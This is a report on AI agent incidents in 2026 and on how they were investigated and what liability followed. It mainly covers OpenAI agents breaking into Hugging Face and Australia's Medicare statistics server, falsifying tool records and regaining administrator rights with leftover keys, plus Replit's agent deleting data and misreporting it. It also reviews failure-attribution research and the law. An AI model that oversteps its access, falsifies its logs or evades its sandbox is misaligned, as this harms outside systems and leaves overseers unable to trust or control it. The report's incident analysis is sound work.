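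OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In return, they could state publicly whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that were not disclosed in the report, and they wrote that it had not.

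OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not run experiments on it. For example, they could not tell new agents that the scorer would accept a calculated flag and see whether the agents still went looking for Hugging Face's data.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call it a "truly independent report". The commenter wrote that METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents, and that OpenAI got good publicity without real scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The investigators partly concede the point about goodwill, writing that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected their judgment calls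 during drafting and redaction. They took no payment beyond the free computing, and they stand by their conclusions.

In the arrangement's favor, it produced evidence nobody else has published. OpenAI had no evident obligation to let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still running. When the investigators showed that the first set was incomplete, OpenAI spent more time assembling a better one. This led to the discovery of the falsified records, which did not reflect well on the company. The terms were also better than some earlier ones. A nondisclosure agreement for METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which examined safety tests of an OpenAI model, had required OpenAI's approval of the published text.

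METR had proposed a more ambitious investigation in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what motives drove a model's misbehaviour and how training had produced them. The August investigation answered the question about motives but not the one about training. It was only partly independent, because the researchers drew their own conclusions but OpenAI could restrict their questions and data.

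### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI had been under pressure to explain itself since July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report after completing a review with external advisers. One adviser, the security company CrowdStrike, helped to "validate key findings" and recommend improvements. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, which had retained it to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI doesn't say which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any.

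The two reports were published on the same day, but they overlap less than readers might expect. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking it was not part of their job.

| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Technical steps of the break-in | Dated, often to the minute | Partly taken from OpenAI and Hugging Face |
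| Main motive | Finding solutions | Learning how the test was scored |
| Falsified tool records | No effect on the logs its graders or monitors see | Present in about 7% of transcripts |
| Missed warnings | Admitted, with few details | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI and the investigators disagree less about motive than OpenAI's technical report suggests. In that report, OpenAI gives only the older theory, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. In its blog post, OpenAI repeats this theory but also explains the mistaken belief about the scorer, much as the investigators do.

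*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical comparison on LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning and none from OpenAI's employees. The blog post does quote many chains of thought, but it includes nothing similar from the staff. The public can therefore read an agent's reasons for joining the attack but not the on-call team's reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June.

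OpenAI's report is also the only detailed account of what happened after 13 July, the end of the period the outside investigation covered. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator rights, and other agents took control of a research cluster the same day. An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to start shutting the tests down about five and a half hours later. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the earlier signals.

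## Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 2026: a breach reported twelve weeks later

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs it, publishes Medicare spending figures on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending broke into the server behind that website. Hugging Face had caught its intruders within days, but Services Australia apparently didn't know about the breach until OpenAI emailed it in September. OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach at the time either, and found it by searching its old records.

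### From a research question to a break-in

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. According to the transcript (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026), OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information, and obtained both public and non-public files.

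Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds detail from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare portal.

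OpenAI said in its email to Services Australia that the model had discovered that the server would run commands entered through the portal's public reporting interface, which visitors use to request tables of figures. The server would obey these commands even from someone with no account or password. The agent used the interface to read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtain a list of files, and create a small test file and read it back.

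Albanese's description of the task suggests that researchers wanted figures on health spending, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", which would make the research question an exercise. Both can be true if the research team was running the exercise. In that case, perhaps nobody was waiting for the answer or had a reason to check how the agent got it.

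### Ninety-seven days

The tabled documents and Albanese's statement give dates for most of what followed. The date of the first contact with OpenAI comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

| Event | Time in eastern Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June, about 4–5 am | 0 |
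| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 at most |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2:42 am | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw and notify Australia's cyber security agency | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 95 |
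| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June because it was still 18 June in the United States. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days between the break-in and the email, starting from the American date and ending on the Australian one. The actual interval was just under 83 days.

OpenAI therefore accounts for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the breach, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is not very convincing, because the email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long and offered the supporting evidence separately. OpenAI could probably have written much the same email in August.

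Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, before the breach became public. Marles later said Altman had not mentioned it. The August record came from the security team, so it doesn't show that Altman knew.

The Australian side was also slow. OpenAI had written to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day but didn't see the email for nearly 36 hours, so they probably skipped a check or missed the email during one. They saw it on a Friday afternoon and began testing the claim on Monday.

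OpenAI had presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one. On Monday the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". Outsiders routinely report flaws to such an inbox, but it was unusual that OpenAI's own agent had already used this one to run commands on a government server. That fact took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

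The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the official review of the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

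Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, according to Information Age. Albanese said the government had used the time to establish the facts. But Services Australia had waited 12 days to accept OpenAI's offer of a briefing, even though OpenAI knew most of those facts.

### What the two sets of records could show

OpenAI held the transcript, which would be the best evidence of what the agent read. But an agent can save a file to its sandbox without displaying it, and the transcript might then show only the file's name. An investigator would need the sandbox's disk as well.

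Services Australia held the server's logs, which could show requests arriving before dawn on 19 June and perhaps which files the server opened in response. The agency could hardly have identified the culprit from them. The agent had used no account, so the agency would have had little more than a network address, which would not reveal that the visitor was an AI agent. Hugging Face, by contrast, had recovered some of the agents' own logs.

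Services Australia seems to have noticed nothing in June. Information Age's timeline has no entry for the agency between the break-in and OpenAI's email, and the blocks the agent met were presumably automatic refusals that alerted nobody. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Ax Sharma, whose main concern was how long OpenAI and the government took to detect the incident. However, the government apparently didn't detect it at all and learned of it only from OpenAI's email.

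Albanese did not say how long Services Australia keeps its server logs. If the agency kept them for 60 days, the relevant entries had expired more than three weeks before OpenAI's email. If it kept them for 90 days, the entries would have expired on 17 September, giving staff six days to save them after first seeing the email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, entries in a 90-day log would have had five weeks left before they expired.

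Services Australia's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. This showed that the method OpenAI described would work, but not whether the agent had used it in June or done anything else.

The test file could have provided a better check. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of the model deleting data, so the file may still have been on the server, with a creation time to compare with the transcript. Albanese said Services Australia had told him that the agent wrote files to the server. He didn't say whether staff had found the files there or had relied on OpenAI's email, which mentions only one. If staff found more than one, OpenAI's account was incomplete.

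By 14 September, staff were repairing and strengthening the system while the investigation continued. It was reasonable to fix the vulnerability quickly, since anyone else could have used it. But unless staff first copied the server's disk and logs, the repairs risked destroying evidence, as did Lemkin's rollback and OpenAI's replacement of its package server.

### Personal data and the other websites

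In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or had set up continuing access. Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, reports a similar assurance about patient records.

When Albanese announced the breach, he said that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage" and that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of Services Australia's network. Marles went further the same day, saying that the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics, that the impact was "relatively minor", and that the system had "not been in any way compromised", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

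The reassurance about patients is plausible mainly because the portal publishes statistics, and a server that holds only totals has no individual records to expose. However, Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the portal as "containing private information", which doesn't match Albanese's description of its contents as non-sensitive.

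Marles's statement about the system is harder to defend. An outsider had run commands on the server, read its settings and written to its disk, which most security staff would call a compromise. Marles may have meant that the damage had not spread to the agency's wider network. Settings files sometimes contain passwords for other systems, so whether that is true depends on which settings the agent read, which the transcript could show.

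Less is clear about the other government systems. When Albanese spoke, investigators were still working out which ones the agent had affected. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, counts three more that were "potentially compromised", and Bot Mutiny writes that the model "reached" four in all. The two counts agree if the fourth is the Medicare portal. But if the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare is among the four, the total includes a failed attempt to get non-public data. OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to "Australian government websites", and the plural suggests that at least one other site involved more than a failed attempt. Marles's reassurance covered only the Medicare data.

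### How OpenAI found the case

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its agents' earlier activity. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Nobody could read that many, so OpenAI must have relied heavily on automated searches. Those searches could have missed a good deal, as could the one behind the first transcripts OpenAI gave the outside investigators.

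OpenAI still deserves some credit for searching its old records and writing to an agency that would probably never have found out about the breach by itself. Microsoft, by comparison, never described a search for earlier victims of EchoLeak.

The review produced a series of disclosures:

- On 16 September, OpenAI published six incidents and announced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report.
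- By 26 September, it had disclosed that its models had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).
- On 16 October, it added four cases involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

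By then OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. The Medicare breach, in June, fits this pattern of incidents that came to light much later. The clustering could mean that the agents behaved worse in those months, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many runs OpenAI searched from each month. The true number of cases may be higher than 19, because that figure includes only those OpenAI found and chose to publish.

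### Apology, review and possible charges

Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and the use of a public inbox. OpenAI's first reply was defensive. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "notified the organizations" and was providing technical information. The statement was true but addressed neither complaint.

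Five days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI apologised, accepting that its models had accessed the websites without authorisation and that it "should have handled our response better". It also promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and an emerging global challenge. That may be a fair description of the break-in, but telling a victim promptly was not a new problem.

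The taskforce, led by Albanese's department (PM&C), included Services Australia, so the agency helped review an incident involving its own server and inbox. The review still criticised both sides. PM&C called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", though it found the company constructive afterwards. It also urged government agencies to replace old technology and put fewer systems on the public internet. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, also describes gaps in Australia's defences. Marles, however, emphasised that the review had found the country's protections "really good".

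On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. One was to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". A deadline that began when a company discovered an incident would have shortened the 29 days between discovery and reporting, but not the 54 days before discovery. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, also wanted the government to specify what skills investigators of serious AI incidents must have.

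It is still unclear from the public accounts whether the matter was referred to police. In September Albanese said he would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, which would raise the question of whether an agent's operator can be guilty of unauthorised access. On 10 November a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and Albanese did not answer directly. The recommendations he released that day include considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model they developed.

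## Which evidence decided the cases and which was missing

No two of the eight cases turned on the same kind of record.

| Case | Decisive record | Who held it | Most important missing record | Check by anyone outside the companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The restored database, which disproved the agent's claim that the data was gone | Jason Lemkin, the customer | Replit's database log | None |
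| Amazon Web Services | None is public | Amazon | The internal report | None |
| PocketOS | The API request that deleted the volume | PocketOS; Railway confirmed it | The transcript of the Cursor session | None |
| Copilot data theft | The researchers' demonstrations | Aim Labs and Varonis | Microsoft's logs of requests to outside servers | Researchers showed the flaws; nobody checked that no customer was affected |
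| Copilot audit log | A test in which Copilot read a file and the log omitted it | Zack Korman, who ran the test | The omitted file names | Office 365 IT Pros tested the fix |
| Hugging Face | The agents' logs from an outside sandbox, matched with the platform's own | Hugging Face, once it had recovered them | OpenAI's transcripts | Partial, through the OpenAI investigation |
| OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | OpenAI | The message board from before the server was rebuilt | Yes, by Wijk and colleagues, on OpenAI's terms |
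| Medicare portal | OpenAI's record of the agent's run | OpenAI | The server's logs for 19 June, if they survive | None; the government reviewed its own response |

Outsiders read the operator's own transcripts only in the OpenAI case. In most of the other cases, the public has to rely on one company's unverified account or on two companies that happened to confirm each other's account.

The eight incidents are not a representative sample. Each became public because someone had evidence and a reason to share it, whether a customer posting on X, employees speaking to a newspaper, or researchers whose job is to publish flaws. An incident that left no usable record would rarely become public, so decisive records are probably less common than the table suggests. The sample also leaves out companies that had complete logs, found the cause quickly and did not disclose the incident. It can therefore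 show what kinds of gaps occur in the evidence, but not how often they occur.

### What the agent did, and why

In some cases, though not all, the affected system's log settled what an agent did and the transcript settled why. PocketOS comes close to this pattern, since the API request showed what the agent did and only the unpublished transcript could show why. The OpenAI case also supports the pattern, because only the transcripts made clear why the agents acted as they did.

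Four cases don't fit:

- Services Australia apparently noticed nothing on the Medicare server, so even the account of what happened there came from the agent's side.
- Hugging Face needed the agents' logs to put the commands in order.
- The gap in the Copilot audit log was in the system-side record itself.
- A transcript of an EchoLeak attack would have contained no tool call that sent data, and the reason for the theft would have been in the attacker's email.

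Replit and Amazon published too little to test the idea. A successful restore, rather than a log or transcript, settled the main dispute at Replit.

The better-supported findings rest on two matching records that different parties controlled. At Hugging Face these were the sandbox logs and the platform logs, and in the OpenAI investigation they were the transcripts and the messages on the server. Amazon held both sets of records for its own outage, and Microsoft held the logs behind its assurance about EchoLeak, so outsiders had no independent record to compare with either company's account. An investigator who has one good log should therefore look for a second that the holder of the first could not have written.

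### Five causes of missing records

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | File names in some Copilot audit entries | Test the log regularly with known actions |
| Nobody kept it | Copilot audit entries older than 180 days | Keep logs longer, and warn customers before the entries expire |
| The repair destroyed it | Possibly Lemkin's chat about the deletion, which his rollback may have discarded | Copy everything before restoring or rebuilding |
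| Another company held it | Railway's offsite copies of PocketOS's data | Agree in advance whom to ask, what they will search and how soon |
| The holder did not publish it | Amazon's internal report | Require publication, or let an outsider read the full record |

A remedy for one of these causes does little for the others. Replit, Amazon, and either PocketOS or Cursor probably had the records that outsiders most wanted, so better logging would not have changed what the public knows about those three cases. Copying the evidence before a repair takes the least effort, and it is the only remedy an operator can always carry out without anyone else's agreement.

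A record can also be lost for more than one of these reasons. The Medicare server's logs may have expired while OpenAI held the only evidence that they mattered. Telling a victim promptly therefore helps preserve evidence, even when the first message has few details.

Outsiders often can't tell whether missing evidence is lost or only unpublished. The messages on OpenAI's first board may be gone, or OpenAI may not have released them. The distinction matters because a company can still publish evidence it has kept.

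Companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish a raw transcript, since it can contain working passwords or customers' data. They can instead let outsiders read the unredacted text, as OpenAI did.

### Why many traces leave out the text

Some records are never created because monitoring software omits them by default. Companies commonly monitor software with traces, which are made up of spans. Each span is a timed record of one operation, such as a request to a model. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces, and its conventions for generative AI specify what the span for a model request should contain.

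OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed monitoring tools to capture prompts and the model's replies but did not require it. Any tool that captured them had to let users switch the feature off, partly because people may type sensitive or personal information into these applications. In mid-2025, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* advised tools not to capture user input or model output by default. One reason it gave was that sending large amounts of data to a monitoring system can slow the application down.

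The default is still to leave out the text of prompts and responses. According to TrueFoundry, a company that sells tools for running AI models, the current conventions put chat history, inputs and outputs in a separate event marked "Opt-In", which some programming languages don't support yet. NVIDIA also requires users of its guardrails software to switch on content capture, and warns that full prompts and responses can contain personal data.

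OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development" and advises existing tools not to change the version of the conventions they use by default. Traces from two companies may therefore follow different versions.

In the invented case of Dana's deleted customer table, a trace with these defaults could show that the agent had called a model shortly before the deletion, and which model it was. It would not contain Dana's request or the model's reply.

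The text that explains an agent's mistake may also include private information, such as a patient's history or an employee's complaint. To protect it, a company can store this text separately from the main trace, let only a few people open it, and delete it after a fixed period. The company has to set this up before an incident, because it can't capture the text once a run has finished.

No public evidence shows that this default caused a gap in any of the eight cases, but an experiment in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) indicates its likely effect. The researchers collected 220 failed runs with everything the agents had received and produced, then asked an AI system to name the step where each run went wrong. It was right 30% of the time with the full record, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% when the description of the agents and their set-up was also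 removed. Accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

Researchers call this task "failure attribution", meaning attribution of a failure to its cause, not of an action to an account or company. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the automated version, in which several agents work on a question together and fail to answer it correctly. A method has to identify the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, by naming the step where it occurred and the agent that made it.

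The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 agent systems. Of the logs, 126 have at most ten steps, and the other 58 are mostly much longer, with up to 130. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Its best result for identifying the exact step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, every method scored close to zero. This is partly because Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the failures.

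Results on the short logs have since improved a great deal. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published result for a system without access to the correct answer. The system builds a graph showing which steps reused earlier work, then follows it backwards from a suspicious step and checks each link against the log. Using Claude Opus 5, it came within three steps of the error in 84% of the short logs. Three steps is a generous margin, though, because a seven-step window covers most of a ten-step log.

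Errors are still hard to locate in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 long failed runs in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and identified the exact step in 24.1% of them. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested its own method and eight earlier ones on the same runs, which average 156 steps. Its method found the most errors but still missed more than three quarters. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that simply asking a strong model, Claude Opus 5, can also work fairly well.

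| Logs | Tested by | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all logs, 2025 | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, longer logs | Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, some of the longer logs | Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| LongRCA Bench | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

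The results for longer logs depend heavily on the set-up. When Bakish and colleagues asked Opus 5 directly, it named the right agent in only 50% of the longer logs and the right step in 22%. They used all 58 logs, whereas Zheng and colleagues, judging by their percentages, tested on only 28, so a few logs could account for much of the difference.

A model may also contain information about the error that doesn't appear in its answers. When Zheng and colleagues asked the small model Qwen 7B for the faulty step, it identified the step in at most 14.3% of the short logs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations identified it in 47.6%. The classifier needs labelled failures for training and access to the activations, and a company using a hosted model doesn't have that access.

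### Why some scores are misleadingly high

Some published scores are far higher because researchers planted the errors themselves. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors but in only 27.1% of natural failures. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested one agent system, Magentic-One, and found 80.9% of planted errors but only 31.0% of natural ones.

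Planted errors can be easy to spot without understanding the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a classifier that scored each step only by its own words. It found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in two of the agent systems they tested. In one of these systems, the agent's reasoning text also stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning after the error.

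Natural failures can produce inflated scores too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the failures it studied. In most of these runs the agent had given up, and the convention was to label the point where it gave up. The researchers replayed the runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

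There may be no single right answer about which step was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently annotated 289 logs disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases.

The definitions of the blamed mistake also differ. Zhang, Yin and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame the missed check if a later agent had the job of catching that mistake. At PocketOS, the earliest mistake might be the agent's decision to use an unrelated token. If the software had an approval step that should have stopped the deletion, the missed check would be at that step.

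### What an investigator could do with these tools

A tool with 24% accuracy on long logs picks the wrong step about three times in four, so an investigator could not responsibly present its answer as the cause of an incident without checking it. The step it picks is more useful as a place to start reading. Luo and colleagues' method came within five steps of the error about a third of the time, and that eleven-step window is only 7% of an average log in their test. It makes sense to read those steps first, as long as the investigator is prepared to read the rest.

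Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs in their test, so a company could afford to run something similar on every failure. People would still have to check the answers, which was the bottleneck for Wijk and colleagues.

Investigators have an advantage over these tools because they usually know what harm occurred and can work back from it. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar approach, starting from users' complaints. In 50 logs from telecommunications work, its method found at least one true cause 47% of the time, but on average only about a fifth of the steps it named were true causes. More capable models did not clearly do better.

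Incident logs can also be less trustworthy than the logs in these tests. A tool that treats every logged result as accurate could identify the wrong step as the cause if an agent has falsified its records, as some did at OpenAI.

The three methods from Zhang, Yin and colleagues are more reliable across many failures than on any single one. On the longer Who&When logs, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they made many errors on individual logs. They are therefore better suited to an inquiry into hundreds of runs, like the one at OpenAI, than to finding out why an agent deleted a database.

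## How responsibility was assigned

Whether a company caused harm, whether it was at fault, and whether it is legally liable are separate questions. Replit's agent deleted a customer's data, so Replit's product caused the loss. Replit was at fault if it should have kept an agent doing development work away from live data. It was liable only if a court could order it to pay, which depends on its contract with the customer and on local law.

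In public, the companies in the eight cases talked mostly about what caused the incidents. Some accepted part of the fault, but none is known to have accepted legal liability.

| Case and company | Did it accept causing the harm? | Did it accept fault? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes, in the platform's design | Promised refund, separate databases |
| Amazon Web Services | Yes for the outage, but not for Kiro's part in it | It blamed a user's error | Peer review and training |
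| PocketOS: Railway | Its system carried out the request | Partly, for unclear token creation | Restored data, a delay on deletions |
| PocketOS: Cursor and Anthropic | No public statement | No public statement | Nothing public |
| Copilot data theft: Microsoft | No, it said no customer was affected | Not discussed | A fix and a public CVE |
| Copilot audit log: Microsoft | No notice to customers | No notice to customers | A silent fix |
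| Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems: OpenAI | Yes | Partly, for missed warnings | Two reports, a lawsuit by California |
| Medicare portal: OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for its slow response | Apology, task force, government review |

Amazon blamed "user error", but that argument would make little difference if a customer sued, because the user was Amazon's own engineer and an employer is normally liable for mistakes that employees make at work.

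Replit and Railway changed their products within days, after customers complained publicly and before any court or regulator was involved. Microsoft faced much less pressure over the audit log, because few people knew of the fault until Korman published his account.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes two claims. The state can win either one without proving that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in.

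The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to mislead the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strong safeguards while removing them from the models it was testing.

The second claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. In 2017, a California appeals court applied this rule to makers of lead paint and looked for proof that they had known of the hazard. What OpenAI knew before July is therefore likely to matter a great deal.

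Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a "flawed and exploitable" environment and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own account of May and June supports the point about warning signs.

The paper that introduced the ExploitGym benchmark, published in May, also helps California's case. According to seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper had co-authors from OpenAI and described agents looking for weaknesses outside the ones assigned to them. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in those tests, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different weakness from the specified one. Using the wrong weakness in a test is very different from attacking another company, so the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May is better evidence that the company could have expected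 trouble outside its own network.

OpenAI has called the incident "unprecedented". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson also said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That complaint is hard to reconcile with a defence that nobody could have foreseen the attack, because if every laboratory knew about the problem before July, OpenAI could have planned for it. But Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed their own agents' break-ins only after OpenAI did, so those disclosures don't show what OpenAI knew when it ran the test.

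The same defence will be harder to use in future cases, whatever the court decides about the July incident. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see such incidents as foreseeable and expect any company using advanced agents to have reasonable protections.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that others lost, and give up profits from those practices. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents that Bonta alleges as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement once for every person it reached. The order to change practices may matter more to OpenAI than a penalty of either size.

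*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta as telling a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." OpenAI hasn't publicly tried to blame a machine. The question of what a machine "intended" comes up much more under hacking law.

### When no person chose the break-in

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a prosecutor would have little trouble proving unauthorised access but would find it harder to prove intent.

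Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems and that this purpose is enough. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, disagrees. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports his view that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" because there was no sign that anyone had told the agents to enter another network.

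A ruling of 4 August 2026 gives Raj some support. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon's website for its user. Amazon had refused to allow this and obtained a court order against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that only a person can "access" a computer under the CFAA, that the assistant is a tool, and that the user had therefore accessed Amazon's website.

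By the same reasoning, if an agent is a tool, OpenAI was the one using it, because no customer was operating its agents. But a tool has no legal intention that a court could attribute to its owner, so a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's staff had that intention. The company says they meant the agents to stay inside a sandbox. The court also limited its ruling to the facts of the case, particularly that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might rule differently if an agent contacts another company's servers by itself.

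Schneier asked why OpenAI hadn't been charged, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to cause damage. The cases differ because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. Under the 1991 ruling, a prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intended the access, but doesn't have to prove intended damage.

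Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite a CFAA clause about recklessly causing damage and argue that a company might be reckless if it removed the safeguards from a capable hacking model and tested it with some connection to the internet. But the clause still requires that the person "intentionally accesses" a computer.

A federal prosecution looks unlikely for now. In June the White House told prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to access computers illegally. But in September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, which doesn't describe OpenAI.

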